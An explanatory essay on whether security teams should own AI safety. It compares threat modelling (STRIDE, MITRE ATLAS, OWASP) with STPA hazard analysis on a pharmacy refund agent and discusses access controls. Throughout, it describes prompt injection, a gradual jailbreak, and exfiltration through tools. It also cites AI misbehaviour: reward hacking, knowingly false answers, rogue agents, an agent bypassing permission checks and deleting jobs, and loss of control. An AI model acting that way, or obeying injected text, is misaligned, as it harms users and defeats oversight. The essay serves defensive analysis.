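# Should security professionals own AI safety?

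## What do "safety", "security" and "ownership" mean here?

AI safety means keeping AI systems from causing harm, whether or not anyone intends it. AI security means protecting those systems, and anything they can access, from people or programs that try to subvert, steal or exploit them. The two overlap, and many organisations now hand both to the security department and its head, the chief information security officer (CISO). Whether that is sensible depends partly on what "safety" and "security" cover, and partly on what it means for a team to "own" a problem.

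In November 2022 a man named Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that he could buy a ticket at the standard price and claim the reduced rate within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund because another page on the site ruled out retroactive claims. As Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha recount in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, the airline suggested to a small-claims tribunal that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "remarkable" and in 2024 awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars.

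Suppose the chatbot is on a pharmacy's website and its wrong answer is about a medicine's dose. The company would presumably still be responsible, but it is much less clear who inside the company should be. Nobody broke in, the customer-service department wanted the chatbot, another firm probably trained the model behind it, and the security team may have approved the purchase. In *AI Security vs. AI Safety*, HackerOne tells CISOs that they are responsible for managing harmful output, including dangerous instructions, and that most security leaders in its own survey already are. HackerOne sells security testing, so it has an obvious interest in that answer, though the answer could still be right.

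### How a model is made, and who can change it

Current chatbots run on a large language model, a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by repeatedly adjusting these weights, which often start out random, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. In the first stage, pre-training, the adjustments make the model better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, gives the example that the likeliest word after "four score and seven" is "years". This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

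The resulting "base model" contains a lot of information but is not yet very useful. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. They then use reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's outputs and adjust its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

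A training score is only a proxy for what developers want, so a model can score well without doing it. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) mentions a robot that achieves an environment free of messes by disabling its own vision so that it finds none. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task. Alignment is the broader goal of making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend.

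This kind of training doesn't produce a set of rules that an engineer could read and correct. Rescorla points out that ordinary software is largely predictable in normal use. But even a model's designers can't reliably predict how it will respond to a new input, including one that closely resembles the training data, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different days.

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as sending mail, running code or moving money. The model produces only text. A surrounding program sends it the user's request and a description of each available tool. If the model's output names a tool in the agreed format, the program runs that tool and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats, usually without notifying the user, until the model produces an ordinary reply. To book a meeting with Alice and Bob, an agent would call one tool to find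 out when they are free and another to create the invitation. An error that would only put a wrong sentence in a chatbot's reply can therefore make an agent take a wrong action. Rescorla cites a Meta employee working on safety and alignment whose agent tried to delete all her messages.

The company that trains a model (the developer) and the company that puts it in front of customers (the deployer) are often different, though developers are also deployers because they use their own models internally. The developer can retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs for every customer, or decline to release it. A deployer that rents a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps secret, has much less power over it, although Rescorla notes that some developers let customers fine-tune a model, or train it a little further for their own application. With an open-weight model, whose weights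 anyone can download, the deployer can run and retrain its own copy. The deployer also controls the setting. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* lists the choices: where the chatbot appears, which subjects it invites questions about, which account information it can reach, whether it can take actions, and which questions go to a human being. A security team at a developer therefore works alongside people who can change the model, while a security team at an airline can restrict the model, monitor it, replace it or switch it off, but usually depends on somebody else to repair it.

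### Where writers draw the line between safety and security

The usual distinction between safety and security is whether an adversary is involved. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Its example of a safety failure is a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data, so under these definitions the pharmacy has a safety problem.

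They explain the reasoning with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob recomputes the number on arrival. If the two numbers differ, he knows something went wrong. The method fails against Eve, who changes the message on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. The damage is the same in both cases, an altered message, but only Eve adapts to the defence. This seems to be the best reason for distinguishing safety from security.

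Rescorla makes the same distinction, which he calls "conventional (but not universal)". He defines safety issues as those in which "none of the parties are malicious", so a user's deliberate attempt to get malware from a model is a security issue.

Intent is hard to work with in practice. In January 2024, a DPD customer who could not get help with a missing parcel asked the delivery firm's chatbot to write a poem criticising the company and then to swear. It did both, as Mint's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’* recounts. It is unclear whether he was an adversary. Qi and colleagues concede that casual users who provoke a system out of curiosity or for amusement fall in a grey area. Rescorla adds people who, after a model refuses their harmless request, try again by claiming that they will lose their job. Whoever responds to such an incident will often not know what the user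 intended, at least not on the first day.

Another usage of "safety" includes deliberate misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and uses "security" for resilience to technical interference. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, similarly defines safety to cover both accidents and harms that a user or deployer causes on purpose, and security as protection of the system itself, along with its weights and data. Both documents use "safety" for harm that the system does to the world and "security" for harm that somebody does to the system.

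*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) goes further and treats a threat as one type of hazard, so a safety assessment can include a security assessment. Some security writers nest the fields the other way round. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, puts misuse under security. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) says both terms "remain inconsistently defined", then includes accountability in its own definition of security, which would settle much of the ownership question by definition. Chinese has a single word for both ideas, as *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains, and the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its AI Safety Institute in 2025.

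Qi and colleagues argue that this confusion does harm. If academics call for "AI safety" rules assuming that these cover attackers, but the officials who draft them read "safety" in the narrow sense customary in other industries, the rules will omit attackers without anyone having decided to leave them out. Conversely, an organisation preoccupied with determined attackers may pass over a cheap measure that would have prevented many accidents, because an attacker could get round it. As evidence of imbalance, they note that one 2023 technical report on a language model contains "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in connection with attacks on AI. A word count is weak evidence, though the gap here is large.

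They recommend that risk management explicitly cover both sets of objectives, partly because a successful attack is often the first step towards harming bystanders. That argument doesn't settle who should do the work. Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024), of the software company Red Hat, accept much the same premises in *Building Trust* and recommend "distinct yet parallel structures" for safety and security within one risk-management function. So one can agree that safety and security belong together and still not want the CISO to run both.

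### Three things people call "AI security"

"Security" has an ambiguity of its own, which matters once somebody proposes to put "AI security" in charge of anything.

It can mean securing AI systems against outsiders who try to manipulate a model through its inputs, corrupt its training data or extract private information from it. Every organisation that deploys a model has this problem, including the pharmacy.

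It can also mean the use of AI in attack and defence. Models find weaknesses in software, which helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to break in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, mentions a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Rescorla, writing in July 2026, thinks the situation favours attackers for now.

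Security can also mean protecting the laboratories that build the most capable models, above all from theft of the model weights. The typical adversary is a foreign state or a disloyal employee, and most of the defences are the same ones any company with valuable secrets would use, such as vetting staff and limiting who can copy what.

The meanings overlap. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field, describes frontier systems as "both high-value targets for adversaries and sources of new security threats". But success at one may do nothing for another. A laboratory could make its weights impossible to steal and still sell access to a model that obeys instructions hidden in a customer's email. A CISO who has spent a career guarding networks has direct experience of preventing theft, but perhaps little of why models follow such instructions.

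### Five classes of harm

Since the words shift from author to author, it is more reliable to sort harms by how they arise.

In an attack on the system, an attacker subverts or steals the AI system itself. Rescorla describes a malicious email that causes a mail agent to send the user's messages to an outsider when the agent summarises it. This technique is called prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them instead of the user's.

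In misuse by a user, the person giving the instructions intends harm. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so the user may need a jailbreak, an input that gets around this training. Rescorla reproduces one that starts by asking for a novel about a persuasive employee of a ticket company and gradually leads to an email in which he asks a customer for her credit card details. Critics of jailbreak research say that the bomb-making instructions jailbreaks extract are too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues answer that the guardrail is a system property worth protecting in itself, because models will become more capable.

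A malfunction is a failure that involves no ill intent. Examples include the Air Canada answer and the wrong grocery prices given by Olive, the shopping assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths. According to Mint, the wrong prices probably came from a weak link between the model and current price data.

Misaligned action is harder to define. The system competently pursues something its developers and users did not intend. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give the example of an AI that supplies confident answers that survive human checking, although it knows they are false. They distinguish this from a mistake by whether the AI knew it was causing harm against the developer's intent, and they admit to using "a very expansive notion" of knowing. The two can look identical from the outside. The agent that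 tried to delete its user's messages could be either, and the owner of the problem might have to act before anyone finds out which.

Diffuse harm comes from normal use, when nobody attacks the system, it works as designed, and each answer may be correct. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken people's critical thinking. Shah and colleagues use the related term "structural risks" for harms that no change to one person's behaviour or one system's controls would have prevented. They set these aside as largely beyond a developer's power to fix, and a deployer's security team seems unlikely to do better.

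Their list of misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks is close to the five classes, but it has no separate heading for attacks on the system, and defences against theft appear among the measures against misuse. Keeping attacks separate helps with the question of ownership, because security departments already exist to handle them.

The table sets out which classes count as "safety" under four of the definitions above.

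| Class of harm | Lin and colleagues | Rescorla | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the system | No, security | No, security | No, security | No, security |
| Misuse by a user | No, security | No, security | Yes | Yes |
| Malfunction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned action | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a malfunction | Yes |
| Diffuse harm from normal use | Probably, as unintended harm | Only where the system misbehaves | Outside the definition, though the report covers it | Not named |

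The definitions differ mostly on whether safety includes misuse, and this affects what the security team would own. Under the definition that Lin and colleagues favour, the team would take over the harms that have no adversary, which are furthest from its training. Under the broader definitions, it would also take over misuse, where a hostile person tries to get past a barrier, a kind of problem it already knows.

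The broad sense of safety defined at the start covers all five classes whenever an AI system does the harm, including a system that an attacker has hijacked. Stolen weights are an immediate loss to their owner, and they become a safety matter when someone uses them to hurt people.

### What it means to own a harm

"Own" is the least precise of the three terms. A company that announces that security owns AI safety may have given its security team any of several powers.

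The accountable owner is the one person or team that answers for an outcome and has the authority to accept or refuse the risk. At the pharmacy, the owner has to decide whether a chatbot that gets one dosage question in ten thousand wrong is good enough to put online, and has to explain that decision when a wrong answer reaches a patient. The decision needs medical judgement and some idea of what customers would do without the chatbot. A CISO could make it, but knowledge of computer security would help very little.

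A control owner builds and runs a particular safeguard but may not be accountable for the overall outcome. The pharmacy would probably have several: engineers who maintain the filter on the chatbot's answers, a pharmacist who checks a sample of conversations, and a security team that limits which patient records the chatbot can reach. The dose could still be wrong even if every control worked as its owner promised, so somebody also has to be accountable for the result.

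Stop authority is the power to halt a training run, a test or a release without the consent of the team doing the work. DPD disabled its chatbot shortly after the swearing episode, so somebody there could switch it off. Stop authority in the strict sense, which is rarer, would let someone switch the chatbot off over the objections of the department that runs it, even before a failure had drawn public attention.

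Different teams can hold these powers. A security team might run the sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which a developer tests its agents, but have no say in whether the model goes on sale. Or it might be formally accountable for every AI incident but lack the authority to stop a launch. The reach of each power also depends on the kind of company. At a developer, stop authority extends to training runs and internal tests, before any customer has seen the model. At a deployer, it is usually limited to disconnecting a product whose model another company trained and may later change.

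## Does threat modelling work when there is no attacker?

Whoever is responsible for an AI system has to work out in advance how it could do harm. Security teams use threat modelling for this, and a CISO who took over AI safety would probably start with it. Security engineers designed the method around attackers, and a threat model in Rescorla's sense describes those who might try to subvert a system, their capabilities and their objectives. Malfunction, misaligned action and diffuse harm have no human attacker, so it isn't obvious that the method helps with them.

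As a test case, suppose the pharmacy gives its customer-service department an agent that reads customers' mail, looks up their accounts, issues refunds and replies in the pharmacy's name. A human supervisor sets the agent's rules and takes over the cases it passes on. The agent runs on another company's model.

### Threat modelling, step by step

The team first draws a diagram of the system. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) lists the parts to look for: processes, data stores, the flows of data between them, and the external entities that interact with the system. At the pharmacy, the customers, the courier and the model's provider are external entities. The mailbox, the account database and the written refund policy are data stores, and the agent and the payment system are processes.

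Next, the team marks the trust boundaries, where data passes from something the pharmacy doesn't control to something that acts on it, such as from public mail to the agent. Language models make this step harder. An ordinary program treats a customer's mail as data, so it doesn't read the sentence "approve this refund" as a command. But an agent's model receives the mail and the operator's instructions as one stream of text, so the sentence may work as a command. Microsoft's February 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, therefore treats the assembly of that text as a security boundary in its own right.

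The third step is to list the threats. Many teams use STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*. The team takes each element in the diagram and asks whether any of six things could happen to it. Microsoft used to ask its engineers to brainstorm instead, and found that they did a lot better with some structure. Each category corresponds to the loss of one property that a secure system should have:

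- Spoofing is pretending to be someone else, a failure of authentication. A stranger writes in a customer's name and asks for her refund to go to a new card.
- Tampering is changing data or code without permission, a failure of integrity. Somebody edits the refund policy that the agent consults.
- Repudiation is denying an action. A customer claims that he never received a refund, and the log is too thin to prove him wrong.
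- Information disclosure is a failure of confidentiality. A cleverly worded mail gets the agent to send out another customer's orders, which reveal her medicines.
- Denial of service makes the system unavailable. Thousands of very long mails fill the queue and run up the bill for the model.
- Elevation of privilege means gaining powers one shouldn't have. Hidden text in an attached invoice causes the agent to issue a refund that the sender had no right to order. This is a prompt injection.

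The team then ranks the threats, traditionally by multiplying impact by likelihood. The February guidance advises against this for very large systems, because a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day worldwide. It recommends setting priorities by impact and using likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare, severe failures and automated controls for frequent ones. The pharmacy is much smaller, but it should still rank the leaked medicines above the occasional wrong refund, whichever happens more often.

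Finally, the team chooses controls, such as verifying the sender before paying, marking outside text as untrusted, limiting the agent's permissions and requiring a person's approval for large refunds. Microsoft notes that such controls assume the model may misunderstand what people intend. They can therefore reduce the damage from errors as well as attacks, even if nobody anticipated the error. For example, the approval rule also stops large refunds made by mistake, although it doesn't help a customer whose refund the agent refuses.

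### What ATLAS and the OWASP lists add

STRIDE's categories are general, and "information disclosure" gives little detail about how someone would extract data from a language model. MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base run by the American non-profit MITRE, is more specific. It records adversaries' tactics (their goals at each stage), the techniques they use, and mitigations. In September 2025 it held 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). It also grades techniques by the evidence for them, so defenders can tell which have worked only in a laboratory and which are better established.

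Agents account for much of ATLAS's recent growth. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits one collaborative project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. One of the agent techniques in ATLAS is exfiltration through the agent's own tools. At the pharmacy, an attacker would have the agent send the stolen records with the same mail tool it uses for ordinary replies. A team working from STRIDE alone could easily miss that route. Still, the sample entries from MITRE ATLAS begin with the words "The adversary is trying to", which doesn't fit a refund refused by mistake, because no adversary is involved.

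The lists from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, go somewhat further. The third edition of its top ten for language-model applications, published in August (OWASP 2026), ranks prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which is roughly giving an AI system more power than its task needs. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the next four as risks from suppliers, poisoned data or models, runaway use of computing resources, and misinformation. The last three are leaks of hidden context, flaws in how a system stores and searches text as numbers, and careless handling of the model's output. Excessive agency and misinformation can both do harm without an attacker. OWASP says that the edition draws on thousands of real incidents, but the order evidently reflects practitioners' judgement as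 well. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection stays first despite relatively few recorded cases.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced OWASP's separate list for agents in December 2025. Most of its entries are attacks, such as hijacking an agent's goal, poisoning its memory or forging messages between agents. But it also includes cascading failures, in which a false signal spreads through automated systems with growing effect, and rogue agents, which it associates with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". So the security field has noticed harms without an outside attacker. The list gives the pharmacy only general categories, though, and the team still has to work out which false statement, made to which customer, would hurt someone.

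### A hazard analysis of the same agent

Safety engineers start from the harm and work backwards. One of their methods is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out in *STPA Handbook* and which is widely used in aviation and other high-hazard industries. It is meant to find problems like the one that led to the loss of a spacecraft. The software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface, according to slides from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). Nobody had attacked the spacecraft. Thomas (2024) stresses in *STPA Introduction* that the software also worked as designed, correctly following the rule for a craft on the ground but relying on a false record of where the craft was.

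Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out the method in four stages. The first is to name the losses, which are harms that stakeholders find unacceptable, and the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt this stage to agents by listing the direct and indirect stakeholders, asking what each one values, and defining the corresponding loss for each value.

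The pharmacy's customers value their health, their privacy and the money they are owed, and the pharmacy values its own money. That gives four losses: a patient comes to harm, private information gets out, a customer doesn't receive what she is owed, and the pharmacy pays what it doesn't owe. The hazards include a valid claim that is closed but unpaid, and a patient following advice that is unsafe for her.

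The second stage maps who controls what, and what feedback they get. The agent controls payments and sends advice. The supervisor controls the agent through its rules, and sees a weekly count of closed cases and the total paid out. The supervisor could not tell from either figure that a customer entitled to a refund had given up.

In the third stage, the team considers four ways each control action could be unsafe: the controller doesn't take it, taking it causes the hazard, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. If the action is issuing a refund, the agent may withhold one that the customer is owed, pay the wrong person, or pay before checking whether the customer's bank has already reversed the charge, so that she gets the money twice. Duration matters little for a single payment, but it matters for a request for more evidence, which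 the agent could keep open until the customer stops answering.

The same questions apply to the agent's advice. Suppose a woman with asthma writes that her inhaler seems weak and asks for her money back. Under the returns policy, customers must stop using a faulty product and post it to the pharmacy. The agent repeats this accurately, and she spends four days without an inhaler.

In the last stage, the team looks for the causes. The agent might refuse a valid refund because the courier scans parcels as "delivered" when they reach the depot. The agent would then be applying the right rule to a false record, much as the spacecraft's software did. The team derives a constraint from each cause. For example, the agent may not refuse a claim on the courier's scan alone, or mail mentioning a symptom must go to a pharmacist before anyone replies.

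The table sorts the results of both analyses by the five classes of harm.

| Class of harm | What the team lists with STRIDE | What it lists with an STPA-style analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the system | Hidden text in an invoice triggers a refund; someone edits the refund policy; a crafted mail extracts another customer's orders; a flood of mail blocks the queue | The agent pays on the strength of instructions in an attachment; the agent sends one customer's details to another |
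| Misuse by a user | A stranger claims a customer's refund; a customer falsely denies receiving one | The agent pays someone who isn't owed the money |
| Malfunction | An accidental leak, if the team reads "information disclosure" broadly | The agent refuses a valid refund, pays one twice, or tells an asthma patient to send back her only inhaler |
| Misaligned action | Nothing, as long as the team treats the agent as a trusted part | The agent closes cases by promising refunds that it never issues, because its score depends on closed cases |
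| Diffuse harm from normal use | Nothing | Requests for evidence wear down customers who write with difficulty, so they recover less of what they are owed |

The inhaler case fits its row awkwardly because every component did what the pharmacy had told it to do, but it counts as a malfunction of the service as a whole. The last row resembles an example from Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), which classes unintended differences in service quality between users as a safety failure rather than a security failure.

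STPA can cover attacks as well as accidents. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to a tool in which a language model helps with safety analysis. The hazards it identifies include a report emailed with unresolved errors and a description that someone has tampered with to steer the result. For attacks, though, the pharmacy's STPA list is vaguer than its STRIDE list. It establishes that the agent must not take orders from an attachment, but not how an attacker would hide them there. To work that out, the team would need ATLAS or someone with experience of such attacks.

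STPA also depends heavily on who takes part, because it analyses only the losses that participants name at the start. For threat modelling, Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* suggests inviting engineers, product owners, security analysts and people skilled at testing software. That is a sensible group for finding the hidden text in the invoice, but none of them is likely to think of the inhaler, which might occur to a pharmacist within minutes.

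Finding a hazard does not remove it, either. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent that moves a work meeting because it clashes with the user's appointment for a sexually transmitted disease, then mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. They propose a rule, enforced outside the model, that stops the user's private event details from reaching the mail tool. Automated checks on a formal model of the system found leaks without the rules and none with them, but covered only a limited set of cases. The result is preliminary and depends on someone having labelled the data correctly. The pharmacy would also probably struggle to write an equally exact rule against unsafe advice, which may contain no private data and involve no steps out of order.

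The team could instead widen threat modelling, as Microsoft's February guidance does. The guidance lists users' safety among the assets to protect and adds accidental misuse to the things to model, including people who overestimate the system, use its output outside the intended setting or accept its errors too readily. A team that followed it conscientiously might well find the inhaler case. But the team would then be asking the hazard analyst's question and calling it threat modelling, without STPA's routine of going through every control action, including those the agent fails to take. A search for things that someone might do to the system can easily miss the refused refund, because there the agent failed to act.

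### Treating the model as an insider

STRIDE produced nothing for misaligned action because the team had drawn the agent inside the trust boundary, among the parts they relied on. Some security firms would put the agent outside it. Bishop Fox recommends treating AI agents "like potential insider threats", that is, like employees who have legitimate access and may abuse it, because an agent behaves as a user, a service and a data pipeline at the same time and so doesn't fit the diagram's fixed roles. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* likewise describes OWASP's rogue agents as "autonomous insider threats". The proposal suits what both firms sell, but it does improve the analysis.

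The pharmacy's team would now ask what the agent could do with its existing access if it pursued an aim that nobody had given it. It could pay accounts that no customer had named, report unpaid claims as settled, or leave entries out of the log. Employers have long dealt with people who do these things. They require a second signature on large payments, keep records that the employee can't edit, and have somebody else compare those records with the bank statement. The team can use the same controls without deciding whether the model has aims in any deep sense.

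Threat modelling can even catch accidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary on Anthropic's report of the same name, recounts how an employee's agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because these agents ran outside Anthropic's monitoring. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the permission bypass, whether the deletion was an accident or sabotage.

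These defences are designed to catch someone who exceeds their authority or conceals what they are doing. The agent does neither when it refuses a valid refund because of the courier's scan. It has the right permissions, the log is complete, and an investigator looking for a hidden motive would find that it was trying to apply the refund policy. The inhaler reply is harder to catch, because a supervisor who checked it against the returns policy would approve it. A loyal human clerk could have sent the same reply. Responding with more suspicion may make things worse, because each extra approval delays money to people who are owed it.

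The gap extends to large harms. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies hazard analysis to people losing control of AI systems altogether, and observes that each AI might operate exactly as trained and still lead to hazards. An organisation that searched only for treacherous models would miss this route to losing control.

### What frontier developers call a threat model

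The companies that build the most capable models already use "threat model" more broadly, to mean something like "a route to very serious harm". According to the commentary on Anthropic's report, the company assesses four threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk, one for novel weapons and one for the rest. Only the weapons risks centre on a malicious person. Misalignment is a danger from the model itself, and automated AI research could be dangerous without any attacker. Shah and colleagues' list of risks for Google DeepMind is similarly broad and includes mistakes and misalignment as well as misuse.

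Anthropic's threat models could easily confuse a CISO. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls offensive hacking the biggest driver of change in the document, yet hacking isn't one of the four threat models and has no chapter or formal rating of its own. A CISO who came from a bank and asked for the company's threat models would receive an assessment of misalignment but no separate one of hacking.

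Adopting the wider word also doesn't mean adopting the hazard analyst's procedure. Mylius examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in 2025. He found references to workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no description of a systematic way to identify hazards. The companies may do more than they publish, and some may have changed their practice since then. The effort required seems a weak excuse for omitting a systematic analysis, at least for a first attempt. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight, and the service was much better understood than a frontier model is.

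## What can access control prevent, and what can it not?

The pharmacy can prevent some of the hazards on its list by making the harmful action impossible. For example, the agent can't send a refund to a stranger's card if the payment system only pays refunds to the card that bought the goods. Security engineers call this access control, which means deciding what each person or program may do and enforcing those decisions somewhere that those people and programs can't alter.

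Rescorla describes current best practice for agents similarly, as assuming that the model will misbehave and trying to limit the damage it can do. For this purpose he would treat the model as "maximally malicious", though he doesn't claim that most models are hostile. Its tools and permissions are then the main limit on the harm it can cause. The assumption is useful because it covers a malicious provider, a prompt injection and a badly phrased instruction, and nobody can currently rule out any of these.

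### Five limits on the refund agent

Least privilege means giving each user or program only the permissions its task requires. The refund agent needs to read the orders of the customer it is answering and refund her original card. It doesn't need to search everyone's orders, change a card number or edit the refund policy. The payment system can also enforce a daily cap on refunds, say $2,000, and hold any payments above it until a person approves them. If the pharmacy only wrote the cap into the agent's instructions, the cap would depend on the model following them, which it might not do.

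The agent should also have its own account instead of using the supervisor's login. Staff can then see in the log which refunds the agent made, and can suspend it without locking the supervisor out. If the pharmacy has a second agent that orders stock, it needs a separate account too, so that a problem with one agent doesn't expose the other's tools.

A default-deny network policy blocks every connection except those on an approved list. The computer that runs the refund agent might connect only to the model's provider, the mail server, the order database and the payment system. This would stop a hijacked agent from uploading records to an unknown server, or an agent from downloading a program from the web by mistake.

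If the agent has to open an attachment, it can do so in a sandbox that contains no customer records or passwords. In August 2026, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, endorsed similar precautions for unattended coding agents: running them in a sandbox, restricting their outgoing traffic, monitoring them, and keeping keys and cloud credentials away from them. Sandboxes can fail, though, and several that AI developers used for testing did in 2026.

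Finally, a person can approve consequential actions before they happen. For example, GitHub's coding assistant can make read-only tool calls without approval but must ask the user before making others (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*). Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who see too many of these requests start approving them without thinking. They suggest asking the user to vouch for the source of an instruction instead of approving each action. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can vouch for the email once and let the agent carry out all ten. In their tests, an agent that planned around such rules needed up to 2.9 times fewer interventions than one that asked about every consequential action. That should reduce fatigue, although a user who carelessly vouches for an email approves all ten tasks at once.

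Handing the approvals to another program also has problems. Willison relays a case in which the automatic check on commands from Anthropic's model Claude let malware start. Claude detected the malware and tried to stop it, but the check blocked that command.

| Limit | Classes of harm it mainly limits | What it lets through at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege, including the cap | Attack, misuse, malfunction and misaligned action | Wrong refunds below the cap, and wrongful refusals |
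| Separate identity | Attack and misaligned action that would use someone else's access | Anything harmful the agent can do with its own account |
| Default-deny network traffic | Attack and misaligned action, especially leaks; some malfunctions | False statements in ordinary replies |
| Sandbox | Attack, malfunction and misaligned action outside the approved tools | Mistakes with the approved tools |
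| Human approval | Attack, misuse, malfunction and misaligned action, if the action reaches a person | Refusals that nobody submits for approval, and bad actions that a tired supervisor approves |

None of the five does much to prevent diffuse harm. The requests for evidence that wear down customers who struggle to write are ordinary emails, which the agent must be allowed to send to do its job.

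### The confused deputy

Suppose a company's print server can read every file, because it has to print everyone's documents. An employee who has no right to open the payroll file asks the server to print it. The server checks only its own permission to read the file, so it prints everyone's salaries. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone with less authority gets to use its authority on their behalf. The usual fix is for the server to check the employee's permission as well as its own.

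Prompt injection has the same structure. The refund agent is allowed to issue refunds, and an email sender who isn't can get it to issue one by hiding text in the email. But the print server's fix depends on knowing who made the request, and a language model has no reliable record of that. It receives the pharmacy's instructions and the customer's email in one stream, with only markers to show where each part begins and ends, and Rescorla notes that these are insufficient to prevent confusion. The model can learn to treat the marked parts differently, but this is learned, like the rest of its behaviour, and sometimes fails.

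In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C called it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Security professionals with a background in websites often assume that prompt injection is a new version of it. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A badly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into the middle of a command, so a visitor can change what the command does by typing a fragment of SQL. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately as a value to fill the gap. The database then can't run that text as a command, whatever it contains. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

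A language model has no such gap, because it processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and tokens from the email go through the same calculation as tokens from the pharmacy's rules. David C therefore thinks developers may never fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, and he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text or training models to give it less weight, but he advises them to rely more on deterministic safeguards, which constrain the system's actions without depending on a model's judgement. He adds that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

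He also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the refund agent could do for a customer only what she could do for herself on the pharmacy's website. It could look up her orders and submit her claim, but something else would have to approve the payment.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

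Operating systems enforce a separation between code and data that language models lack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how operating systems keep code in memory that a program can run but not change, and incoming data in memory that it can change but not run. Whether a practical language model can have a provable separation of this kind is still an open research problem. Several groups have built the separation around the model instead.

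*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains a common access control design that uses two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls the tools, but never reads untrusted text directly. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns values, but can't call any tools. The surrounding program labels each piece of data by its source, gives the same label to anything derived from it, and checks the labels before allowing a sensitive tool call. The program treats any email from outside as untrusted, so nobody has to decide whether it looks malicious.

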